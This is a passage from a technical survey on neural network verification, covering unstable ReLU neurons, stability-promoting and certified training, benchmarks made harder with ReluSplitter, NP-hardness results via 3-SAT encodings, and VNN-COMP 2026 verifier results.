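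Even a small share of unstable neurons can allow many activation patterns. With 121 unstable neurons, up to 2^121 patterns are possible, which is more than 10^36. Yet the solver decided more than 95% of the images for that network without any splits.

All the networks in the table had some form of robust training, so the figures don't show how many neurons ordinary training leaves unstable. The figures also depend on the bounding methods used, and newer methods such as α-CROWN might leave fewer unstable neurons in the same networks.

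Tjeng and colleagues also varied the radius while keeping each network fixed. As expected, larger radii left more neurons unstable. In the small network given certified training for a radius of 0.1, the number rose sharply just beyond 0.102, but two other networks had no such jump. Certified training apparently kept neurons from switching only up to about the radius it was designed for.

### Training that rewards stable neurons

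Xiao and colleagues looked for a way to reduce the number of unstable neurons during training. The natural penalty would depend on whether l and u have the same sign, but such a penalty jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent can't use it. They replaced it with a smooth version, the ReLU stability loss:

total loss = adversarial training loss + λ · Σ −tanh(1 + l·u),

where the sum runs over the neurons and λ controls the strength. The product l·u is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a neuron whose limits are both above or both below zero. With l = −1 and u = 2, the penalty is 0.76, and with l = 1 and u = 2, it is almost −1.

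The smooth penalty mainly affects neurons that are close to becoming stable. With l = −5 and u = 5, the penalty is almost exactly 1, and tanh is so flat there that slightly tighter limits barely change it. The limits come from interval arithmetic, which needs little enough computation to use during training. The penalty includes some neurons that never switch, but it doesn't miss any that do.

The next table shows the results on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. Each row adds one change to the row above. Xiao and colleagues gave the solver two minutes per image, except in the first row, where they gave it an hour and tested only 100 images.

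| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable neurons | Average solving time | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19.00% |
| Penalty on the size of weights | 99.00% | 505 | 22.0 s | 82.17% |
| Removing tiny weights | 98.99% | 503 | 11.7 s | 89.13% |
| Removing the ReLUs of neurons that rarely switch | 98.94% | 278 | 6.4 s | 91.58% |
| ReLU stability loss | 98.68% | 101 | 0.5 s | 94.33% |

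The penalty on weights had the largest effect. It reduces ‖w‖₁, which directly narrows the ranges of first-layer neurons. Removing tiny weights then halved the solving time but barely changed the number of unstable neurons, so part of the speedup came from simpler linear programs rather than greater stability.

The stability loss removed almost two thirds of the remaining unstable neurons and made solving 13 times faster, but lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. A stronger version made solving 65 times faster than with no stability loss, but lowered accuracy by one point. In a larger network with 48,064 neurons, only about 120 were unstable after this training, and the average solving time was 0.27 seconds. Most of the time now went to computing the limits and setting up the problem, which took another 157 seconds.

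Networks with similar numbers of unstable neurons can take different amounts of time to verify. Xiao and colleagues used the stability loss to train networks for radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At those radii, the networks averaged 101, 108 and 102 unstable neurons, but the average solving times were 0.5, 1.1 and 2.8 seconds. They also found individual problems that took a long time despite having few unstable neurons, and did not determine which other properties make a problem hard.

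Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, the stability loss reduced the number of unstable neurons from 666 to 54, but test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. The share of images that the solver could prove robust rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, while the share that withstood an attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The network trained with the stability loss may therefore have been less robust, even though it was easier to verify.

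### Certified training and its cost

The simplest form of certified training is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes the box around a training image through the network using interval arithmetic. For an image x with label y, let s(x) be the network's scores. Let s_worst be the scores with the lower limit for label y and the upper limit for every other label. The loss is

loss = κ·ℓ(s(x), y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(s_worst, y),

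where ℓ is the ordinary classification loss and κ is between 0 and 1. Its first part measures accuracy on the original image, and its second part penalises outputs that the intervals can't rule out. Training usually starts with a tiny box and enlarges it gradually.

The two-neuron example shows why this loss tends to leave few unstable neurons. Take

f = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1,

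as the difference between the scores of two labels. The classification loss is then log(1 + e^(−f)). At the centre f is 2.5 and the loss is 0.08. The true minimum of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47, but the interval bound of −1.5 gives 1.70, so much of the second part of the IBP loss comes from the looseness of the intervals.

Training can reduce this loss by making the weights smaller, which narrows the ranges, or by turning neurons off. If it lowers both biases by 2, both pre-activations range from −4 to 0, so the neurons are off and f is 2.5 throughout the square, and the interval bound is exact. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* notes that interval bounds are usually very weak in deep networks. They can still work well in a network whose weights were trained to suit them.

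A network whose neurons switch less is also less flexible. In the example, f is now constant across the square. This does no harm if the whole square should have one label, but a network must also tell apart images from different classes. Keeping neurons from switching in a box around every training image limits how quickly the network's output can change from one image to another, and the limit tightens as the radius grows.

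Tjeng and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy for training based on the linear relaxation. The small convolutional network with certified training had a test error of 1.89% when trained for a radius of 0.1, about twice that of the adversarially trained network with the same architecture. Its test error rose to 4.23% when trained for a radius of 0.2, 11.40% for 0.3 and 26.13% for 0.4. The residual CIFAR-10 network misclassified almost 73% of the test images, and the verifier proved it robust on about 22%.

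The accuracy a network loses depends strongly on the training method. Xiao and colleagues compared published results on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. A network trained with a linear relaxation was 85.13% accurate and provably robust on 56.90% of the images. A network trained with another method, which passes simple sets of values through the network, was 96.60% accurate and provably robust on 82.00%, although the robustness figure came from only 500 images.

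Certified training can also leave many neurons unstable. In the table of measured shares, training with a semidefinite relaxation left almost 60% unstable. A network can adapt to the kind of bound used in its loss without becoming easy to verify with other methods. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which semidefinite bounds proved robustness on less than 10% of images for a network trained with the linear method. Linear bounds did no better on a network trained with the semidefinite method.

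MTL-IBP, a later method, mixes the interval loss with adversarial training:

loss = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP.

L_adv is the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, L_IBP is the loss from the interval bounds, and α (unrelated to the slope α in bound propagation) sets the balance between them. In the two-neuron example, a successful attack would give L_adv = 0.47. With L_IBP = 1.70 and α = 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.60. A small α puts less weight on tightening the intervals, so the network can stay more flexible and keep more neurons that switch. The intervals may then be too loose to prove robustness, and verification needs tighter bounds or branching. The 2026 verification competition had a benchmark called "challenging certified training" (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

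### Making stable neurons unstable on purpose

In networks trained for stability, verification gets faster as the number of unstable neurons falls, but training also changes the function that the network computes. The easier proofs could come from a simpler function or a wider margin. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by adding unstable neurons without changing the function. Their tool, ReluSplitter, relies on an identity that holds for every z and every threshold t:

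z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t.

If z is at least t, the first ReLU gives z − t and the second gives 0, so the right-hand side is z. If z is below t, the first gives 0 and the second gives t − z, and the right-hand side is again z. ReluSplitter replaces a neuron ReLU(z) with two neurons that compute the two inner ReLUs and a third, in an added layer, that combines them:

ReLU(ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t).

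The general version multiplies one inner neuron's input by a positive number and the other's by a negative number, then divides each neuron's output by its own number. The formula above uses 1 and −1. Each of the other neurons in the layer gets an extra neuron that passes its output on unchanged.

In one of Li and Nguyen's examples, z ranges from 3 to 7, so the original neuron is always on. With t = 4.5, the pre-activation of the first new neuron ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and that of the second from −2.5 to 1.5, so both are unstable. A verifier that treats them separately allows four on/off combinations, although they are never both on, and both are off only when z is exactly 4.5.

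The new neurons also make the relaxation looser. At z = 4.5, both receive an input of 0, but their triangles allow each output to be as high as 0.94. The combined value can be anywhere from about 3.56 to 5.44, although its true value is 4.5. The original neuron had no such error because it needed no triangle. Splitting on one of the new neurons removes the error if the verifier also works out the state of the other.

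Li and Nguyen tested the tool on problems that verifiers could originally solve within one or two minutes. In fully connected networks, they replaced the always-on neurons of the first hidden layer. In convolutional networks, they replaced every filter in the first layer, because the neurons of a filter share their weights. They also built control networks of the same size and structure, using

ReLU(z) = ReLU(s·z) + ReLU((1 − s)·z), with s between 0 and 1.

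Both new neurons in the control are on whenever the original is on, so a neuron that was always on remains stable. The modified problems had three times the original time limit. The next table shows verification times as multiples of the original network's, so 1 means no change.

| Problems | Verifier | Control, average | ReluSplitter, median | ReluSplitter, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
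| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.25 | 1.42 | 2.84 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.85 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 1.10 | 12.61 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Marabou | 0.77 | 1.72 | 6.59 |
| MNIST, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 1.29 | 6.39 |
| MNIST, fully connected | nnenum | 1.58 | 4.73 | 7.49 |
| CIFAR-10, Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 1.87 | 2.99 |
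| CIFAR-10, Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 2.63 | 9.83 |
| CIFAR-10, SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 1.06 | 7.23 |
| CIFAR-10, SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 1.88 | 4.94 |

The averages are much higher than most of the medians because a minority of problems became far harder. The largest increase was more than 180-fold. Many of the other problems were so easy that the program spent most of its time starting up and loading the network, and the new neurons hardly affected that time.

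The averages may understate the effect, since a verifier that runs out of time might have needed much longer. On the two CIFAR-10 sets, 55 modified problems timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Li and Nguyen reran these with a 20-minute limit, and only seven were solved.

In most rows, the control networks took about as long as the originals, so the extra size explains little of the slowdown. The clearest exception is α,β-CROWN on SRI ResNet, which timed out on some control problems but quickly solved their original and ReluSplitter versions, so that average is weak evidence about the effect of unstable neurons. ReluSplitter also chooses its multipliers at random, which Li and Nguyen warn can loosen some relaxations. The multipliers cancel in the triangle relaxation, but they could add to the slowdown with other methods.

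The modified network has the same outputs, minimum, linear regions and counterexamples as the original, so none of these can explain why it takes longer to verify. Difficulty must depend partly on how a network computes its function, and adding unstable neurons can be enough to make an easy problem hard. Each replacement both loosens the relaxation and adds a boundary between activation patterns at z = t, so the experiment doesn't separate these two possible causes.

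## Do few patterns explain why verification succeeds?

Some verifiers visit every activation pattern in the input region, so a network with few patterns is easy for them to verify. In branch and bound, one bound can settle many patterns at once, so the search can be short even when there are very many patterns. It can also be long when there are only two.

### Visiting every region

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a verifier that moves from region to region. For a network with one hidden layer, it works as follows:

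1. Start at any input in the box and record its activation pattern.
2. Flip the state of one neuron, and use a linear program to check whether any input in the box has the resulting pattern.
3. If one does, add the pattern to a list. Repeat step 2 for every neuron and every pattern on the list until no new patterns appear.

The program first finds the neurons whose boundaries cross the box, since only those need flipping. In a deeper network, it repeats the procedure for each layer inside every region formed by the earlier layers. It then solves one more linear program per region to find the minimum of f there.

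In the two-neuron example, the program could start in the left triangle, where both neurons are off. Flipping one neuron leads to the top triangle, and flipping the other leads to the bottom triangle. From either of these, flipping the neuron that is still off leads to the right triangle.

If R regions intersect the box and k boundaries cross it, step 2 checks at most R·k patterns. The work therefore grows with the number of regions, which can be as high as 2^k.

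Other tools pass sets forward through the network. A star set describes a shape by a centre, a list of directions and linear limits on how far the shape extends along them. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), applying a linear layer to a star set is fast, and cutting the set along a flat boundary takes little computation. The exact method starts with one star set, the input box. Whenever a neuron's boundary crosses a star set, the method cuts the set into an "on" part and an "off" part. By the output layer there is about one star set for each activation region in the box, so the running time again grows with the number of regions.

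### ACAS Xu: five inputs and 300 neurons

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are a natural test for these tools. Each has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Several methods can estimate how many regions such a network might have.

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Conceivable patterns, 2^300 | about 2 × 10^90 |
| Upper bound for any choice of weights | about 2 × 10^38 |
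| N^n/n! for 300 neurons and 5 inputs, 300^5/5! | about 2 × 10^10 |

The bound in the middle row comes from the layer-by-layer argument of Serra and colleagues. With five inputs, a layer of 50 neurons can cut an existing region into at most 2,369,936 parts, and the bound is the sixth power of that number.

The last row is Hanin and Rolnick's informal estimate for a random network, so it indicates scale rather than a count. Their proved bound also includes a constant T, raised here to the fifth power, so T = 3 would multiply the bound by 243. In addition, the ACAS Xu networks are trained rather than random, and each property covers only part of the input space.

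Running times suggest that some of these boxes contain far fewer regions still. *NNV* (2020) tested a star-set verifier, also called NNV, on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, using four processor cores.

| Property | Method | Proved | Disproved | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Exact star sets | 42 | 3 | 0 | 1,371 s |
| 3 | Approximate star sets | 29 | 0 | 16 | 52 s |
| 4 | Exact star sets | 42 | 3 | 0 | 470 s |
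| 4 | Approximate star sets | 32 | 0 | 13 | 19 s |

The exact method took about 30 seconds per network on property 3. To process 2 × 10^10 regions in that time, each core would have needed to handle more than 160 million per second, which is impossible when every region requires arithmetic on 50-by-50 matrices. The boxes for property 3 must therefore contain far fewer regions on average.

Larger input boxes are harder for exact methods. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) found exact star sets efficient on properties 3 and 4, but much less so on property 1, whose wide input range contains many linear regions. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), an exact star-set analysis of property 2 ran out of time on three networks. A low number of regions therefore helps to explain why tools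 that enumerate regions succeed.

Even on these small networks, though, most of the proofs didn't need enumeration. The approximate method replaces all the star sets with a single larger one that contains every possible output. It proved 29 of the 42 true cases of property 3 and 32 of the 42 for property 4, in about 4% of the time enumeration took.

The tool nnenum combines the two approaches. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* states that nnenum verifies all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. Its developers write in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) that it uses several levels of abstraction as well as star sets. When a coarse set is enough for a proof, nnenum can avoid cutting it into regions, so its speed doesn't measure how many regions there are.

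### When the number of inputs is fixed

When the number of inputs and layers is fixed, enumerating the activation patterns takes time polynomial in the width, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons, this takes on the order of 50^d steps, or about 3 × 10^8 for five inputs and 10^17 for ten.

A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of the width. At width 50, for example, 2^d × 50² steps would be only 80,000 for five inputs and 2.6 million for ten. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues prove that verification isn't fixed-parameter tractable, even with a single hidden layer, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Adding layers moves the problem up the W-hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that researchers believe to be increasingly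 hard.

Some other questions about the same networks are easier. For one hidden layer, a fixed-parameter algorithm can decide whether two different inputs can give the same output. Froese and colleagues show that with more layers, this question becomes hard too.

A small number of inputs doesn't make verification easy if the depth is unlimited. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with one input. The tent map makes this plausible, because n layers can divide an interval into 2^n pieces, enough to give each combination of n true-or-false values its own piece.

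An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so it can have at most about 10^38 regions. That bound is too large to explain the short running times, which depend on the far smaller number of regions that the particular weights and input boxes produce.

### More patterns can mean less work

Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and when the inputs outnumber the neurons, Hanin and Rolnick's average bound allows all 2^N patterns. Branch and bound can succeed anyway. Consider

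f = 61 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − … − ReLU(x60), with every input between −1 and 1.

Each neuron depends on its own input, so all 2^60 patterns (more than 10^18) occur in the box. The upper line of each triangle is (x + 1)/2, which is at most 1, so the first bound is f ≥ 61 − 60 = 1. The proof therefore needs only one subproblem, whereas a tool that enumerates regions would have to visit all 2^60.

The reverse can also happen. Take 20 identical pairs of neurons on one input:

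f = 0.1 + [ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)] + … + [ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)], with x between −1 and 1.

All 40 neurons switch at x = 0, so there are only two activation regions, and f is always 0.1. But at x = 0 the triangle allows each subtracted ReLU to be as high as 0.5, so the first bound is 0.1 − 20 × 0.5 = −9.9. Suppose the verifier computes the limits l and u only once, as some do to save time. Fixing a subtracted neuron then removes only that neuron's error of 0.5. The point x = 0 satisfies every combination of splits, so the bound becomes positive only after all 20 subtracted neurons are fixed. Whatever order the verifier chooses, the search has at least 2^20 leaves and therefore at least 2,097,151 subproblems.

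If the verifier recomputes the limits, the first split makes every other neuron stable and the search needs three subproblems. Having few activation patterns can therefore help branch and bound, but only if the verifier detects that the neurons' states are linked. It can do this by recomputing limits, adding cutting planes or learning clauses.

The two examples differ in the relaxation's error. In the first, the relaxation has no error at the minimum, so the number of patterns doesn't matter. In the second, the error is 10, far larger than the margin of 0.1.

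### Search trees in published tests

A trained network can also have many possible patterns and still need only a very short search. For the digit classifier with an average of 121 unstable neurons, the solver used by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake needed an average of only 1.9 subproblems. The number of patterns that actually occurred in the boxes is unknown and could have been much smaller than the number possible, but the solver didn't need to count them.

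A cleaner test changes only the verifier and keeps the network and input regions fixed, so the patterns are the same. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* includes such a comparison for ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. ResNet6-A was trained with weak regularisation and ResNet6-B with strong regularisation. The table shows how many of the first 100 test images each version of the verifier proved robust at a radius of 1/255.

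| Version | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|
| One basic bound, no splits | 30 | 58 |
| One bound with multi-neuron constraints, no splits | 39 | 61 |
| Basic bounds, splits chosen by BaBSR | 42 | 61 |
| Multi-neuron constraints and improved splitting | 55 | 67 |
| Upper limit from attacks | 75 | 71 |

On ResNet6-B, a single bound with multi-neuron constraints proved 61 images robust, while the full search proved 67. On ResNet6-A, the single bound proved 39 in an average of 13 seconds, almost as many as the 42 that the search with basic bounds proved in 247 seconds.

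For images that needed splits, adding multi-neuron constraints reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A splitting rule based on those constraints typically reduced it by another factor of 10 to 100. The number of activation patterns was the same throughout, so it can't explain these reductions, which came from smaller relaxation errors and better choices of where to split.

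The number of unstable neurons still matters. According to the same paper, branch and bound works well on smaller networks with relatively few unstable neurons, where each split simplifies the problem substantially. When there are many unstable neurons, removing one triangle leaves most of the error in place. Having few unstable neurons can therefore shorten a search by tightening the first bound as well as by reducing the number of possible patterns.

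### How to write a logic problem as a network

Small trees on trained networks are not guaranteed, because a ReLU network can encode problems that are hard for any known algorithm. The standard example is 3-SAT. It asks whether a list of conditions, called clauses, can all be true at once. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in

A or B or not C.

3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that its solutions are easy to check, but a fast method for finding them would also give a fast method for every other problem with easily checked solutions. Researchers usually cite *Reluplex* for the proof that verification is equally hard. Finding a counterexample is also a problem with easily checked solutions because, given the right activation pattern, one linear program finds the counterexample.

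To encode the clause, let a, b and c be inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if A and B are false and C is true, the only combination that breaks the clause. For the other seven combinations of zeros and ones it outputs 0. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives the number of broken clauses, so the formula has a solution exactly when some input made of zeros and ones gives a total of 0.

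Fractions spoil this encoding. If every input is 1/2, the neuron outputs ReLU(−1/2) = 0, and so does the neuron for any other clause. The network would treat every formula as solved. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) prevents this by also requiring, for each input x,

x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0.

The left-hand side equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

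The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe in their report on the 2026 verification competition, uses this construction. It contains 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, each with 2 to 100 variables and between one and five times as many clauses. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, so the largest can have 700 neurons. Because the creators know in advance which formulas have a solution, the benchmark can reveal wrong answers from a verifier. It isn't a sample of typical problems, and its smallest formulas have only four possible assignments.

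### A clause in four neurons

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an encoding that needs no separate rule against fractional inputs. Each of the three terms in a clause has a value p between 0 and 1, equal to x for a variable and 1 − x for its negation. Three neurons, one per term, compute ReLU(p − 1/2), each with output weight 2/3. A fourth computes ReLU((p1 + p2 + p3)/3 − 1/3), with output weight −1. When the inputs are all zeros and ones, the neurons contribute the following amounts to the output:

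| True terms in the clause | First three neurons | Fourth neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

Any satisfied clause contributes 1/3 and any broken one contributes 0. If all the inputs are 1/2, a clause contributes −1/6, so fractions no longer help. Soltanalian proves in general that rounding every input to 0 or 1 (with 1/2 rounded up) never lowers the total g. For a formula with m clauses, the function

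f = m/3 − g

is therefore above 0 on the whole box exactly when the formula has no solution. Its minimum is one third of the smallest possible number of broken clauses.

Before the first split, the triangle relaxation gives no information about this minimum. At p = 1/2, it allows each of the first three neurons to output 1/4 instead of 0. Together they contribute 1/2 and the fourth contributes −1/6, so the clause appears satisfied with a total of 1/3. This happens for every clause at once, so the first bound on f is 0 whether or not the formula has a solution. Splitting one of the first three neurons fixes whether its variable is above or below 1/2, which amounts to choosing true or false, so branch and bound then resembles a search through truth values.

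These networks are hard to verify even though they use a tiny share of their 2^N conceivable patterns, so a small share is not enough to make verification easy. A formula with 20 variables and 80 clauses needs 320 neurons, of which 240 belong to individual terms. All the neurons for one variable switch together at 1/2, so those 240 neurons have at most 2^20 combined states. Adding the other 80 neurons gives at most 2^100 patterns out of 2^320, fewer than one in 10^66. For larger formulas of this kind, the share shrinks further while the worst-case difficulty grows.

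### Does random noise remove the hard cases?

Hanin and Rolnick showed that noise can destroy the finely tuned weights that give a zigzag network its many regions. Soltanalian's main theorem rules out the simplest version of the idea that hard verification problems also rely on exact weights and so might be too fragile to matter in practice. The theorem applies after independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, is added to every weight and bias and the results are rounded.

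A margin of 1/3 would be too small in a large network, because the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses. The proof therefore uses the stronger fact that it is NP-hard even to distinguish 3-SAT formulas with a solution from those in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum of g is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. A threshold halfway between is m/60 away from both, so the margin grows as fast as the effect of the noise.

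With at least 64 clauses, the noise changes the correct answer with probability below 0.04%. A verifier that was fast on average for every noisy network would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for NP-complete problems, which researchers consider very unlikely to exist. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

The noise is about 200 times weaker than the 0.1 that Hanin and Rolnick used, so the theorem doesn't show that the hard cases would stay hard with as much noise as in their test. The theorem also starts from networks chosen to be difficult, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard. It does show that problems can be hard without perfectly aligned weights.

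### How large must the search tree be?

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) states that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially because verification is NP-hard. This argument also needs the assumption that P ≠ NP. If that holds and every bound takes polynomial time, some networks must produce trees that grow faster than any polynomial, because otherwise branch and bound would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

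The Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a stronger result. In its usual form, it implies that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of clauses. Soltanalian's encoding uses four neurons per clause, so if the hypothesis holds, some branch-and-bound trees must grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This applies to any polynomial-time bounding method, but it doesn't show which networks are hard for a given verifier.

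The example with 20 identical pairs does identify one, and its lower bound of 2^20 leaves needs no unproved assumption. But the bound applies only to triangle relaxations whose limits are computed once. A verifier that recomputes the limits avoids the problem, and a stronger relaxation might avoid it without any splits.

Neither argument gives the size of the tree for an ordinary image classifier. The lower bound of Froese and colleagues doesn't either, because it concerns the running time on the hardest networks with a given number of inputs.

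### Why the patterns seen on data are not enough

Even if data produce few patterns, checking only the regions that belong to them does not verify the whole box. The linear program for each region proves the property at every input in that region, not just at the data points, but not in the other regions of the box.

In the two-neuron example with the constant 1.99, suppose every data point lies in the left triangle. Both neurons are off there, so f = 1.99 and the check succeeds. The counterexamples are along the right-hand edge, where the pattern is different. Showing that no other patterns occur in the box would itself require a proof about inputs outside the data.

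A search can start from the data and still give a guarantee if it accounts for everything nearby. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* searches this way for the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer. The search starts in the region containing the original input and moves outwards through neighbouring regions. Whenever it finds an input with a different answer, it shrinks the search area to exclude anything further away. The result is certain only when the search has visited every region in the remaining area, including those that contain no data points.

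## How large a network can be verified today, and how far can the answer be trusted?

In 2026 a verifier proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the problems for two networks with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Both results come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has compared verifiers every year since 2020.

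### How the competition works

Each problem consists of a network, a property with its input region, and a time limit. Teams choose among equally priced cloud machines, some with a GPU and one with many CPU cores instead. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Problems are grouped into benchmarks, and the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, regardless of the benchmark's size.

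The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half the participants vote for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. The table gives results for five of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Hardware | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | GPU | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | GPU | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
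| NeuralSAT | GPU | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | CPU | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the regular track and all 245 problems in the smaller extended track. A new network could easily give a lower success rate. Nearly a third of the regular problems come from one benchmark of very small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Teams also choose their own tools' settings, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks.

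Vibecheck came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including star sets, mixed-integer programming and tuned slopes, with a GPU branch-and-bound program that its developers describe as "maybe new". Bak had already written the verifier nnenum and helps organise the competition, so the result shows what a coding model can do under expert direction. The organisers counted none of Vibecheck's answers as wrong.

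### What a verifier can do without branching

Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple as a baseline. It runs an adversarial attack, computes a CROWN bound, tightens it with α-CROWN, and then stops, even if the problem is unsolved. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs.

The gap of 1,613 problems reflects much more than the value of branching. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and the organisers count it as taking part in 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. The selection of problems also worked against SuperSimple, because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks (both sets of small colour photographs) exclude images that a basic CROWN bound could verify. SuperSimple proved nothing on either benchmark. Yet α,β-CROWN proved some of the TinyImageNet properties in under a second, which suggests that those needed little or no branching and that SuperSimple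 mainly lacked speed.

On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple decided 149 of 150 problems, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. Results like this help identify benchmarks that have become so easy that simple verifiers do about as well as good ones.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The next table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN decided on networks of different sizes.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Decided |
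|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

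The VGG-16 properties allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. If the input region is small enough, most neurons may be stable even in a very large network. α,β-CROWN took less than 30 seconds for most of these properties but 17 to 18 minutes for each of the three hardest. A proof about one pixel doesn't cover changes to other pixels, so it would be misleading to summarize these results as "VGG-16 has been verified".

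The lattice networks have only two inputs and many zero weights. α,β-CROWN usually decided them, including the largest, in under ten seconds.

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but their attention layers are harder to bound than a ReLU because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input and then apply an exponential function. The radius was 1/255 and the time limit was 100 seconds. The benchmark's creators had removed images with easily found counterexamples and images that a simple bound could verify, so the low solve rate partly reflects how they chose the problems.

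The traffic sign networks round their internal values to 1 or −1. All 36 of α,β-CROWN's answers were counterexamples, and no tool in the competition proved any property of these networks. A high number of decided problems therefore doesn't imply that a tool proved any properties.

### Robust networks that remain hard to verify

Certified training is meant to make networks easier to verify, but verification can still time out. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, which combines interval bounds with adversarial training. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and those alone took about 830 hours of running time.

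The timeouts are numerous enough to affect conclusions about the networks. The table compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 2/255.

| Network | Correct on original images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The checks don't establish which network is more robust. The standard network appears more robust, but if the property held in every check that timed out, the totals would be 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wider one.

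For the competition, Kaulen chose ten problems per network, including three that had timed out in his own runs and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 problems, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 33, and no other tool solved more than 20. SuperSimple found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but no proofs, so the difficulty on this benchmark lay in proving true properties.

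### Stopping hopeless runs early

A verifier that is going to time out would do better to stop at once. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, train a classifier to predict such failures. The method works as follows:

1. Run the verifier to its time limit on a set of training problems for the network, recording its progress at regular checkpoints.
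2. Train a separate classifier for each checkpoint to estimate whether a run will time out.
3. On a new problem, pause at each checkpoint and consult the classifier. If its confidence in a timeout exceeds a threshold θ, stop and report "unknown". Otherwise, continue.

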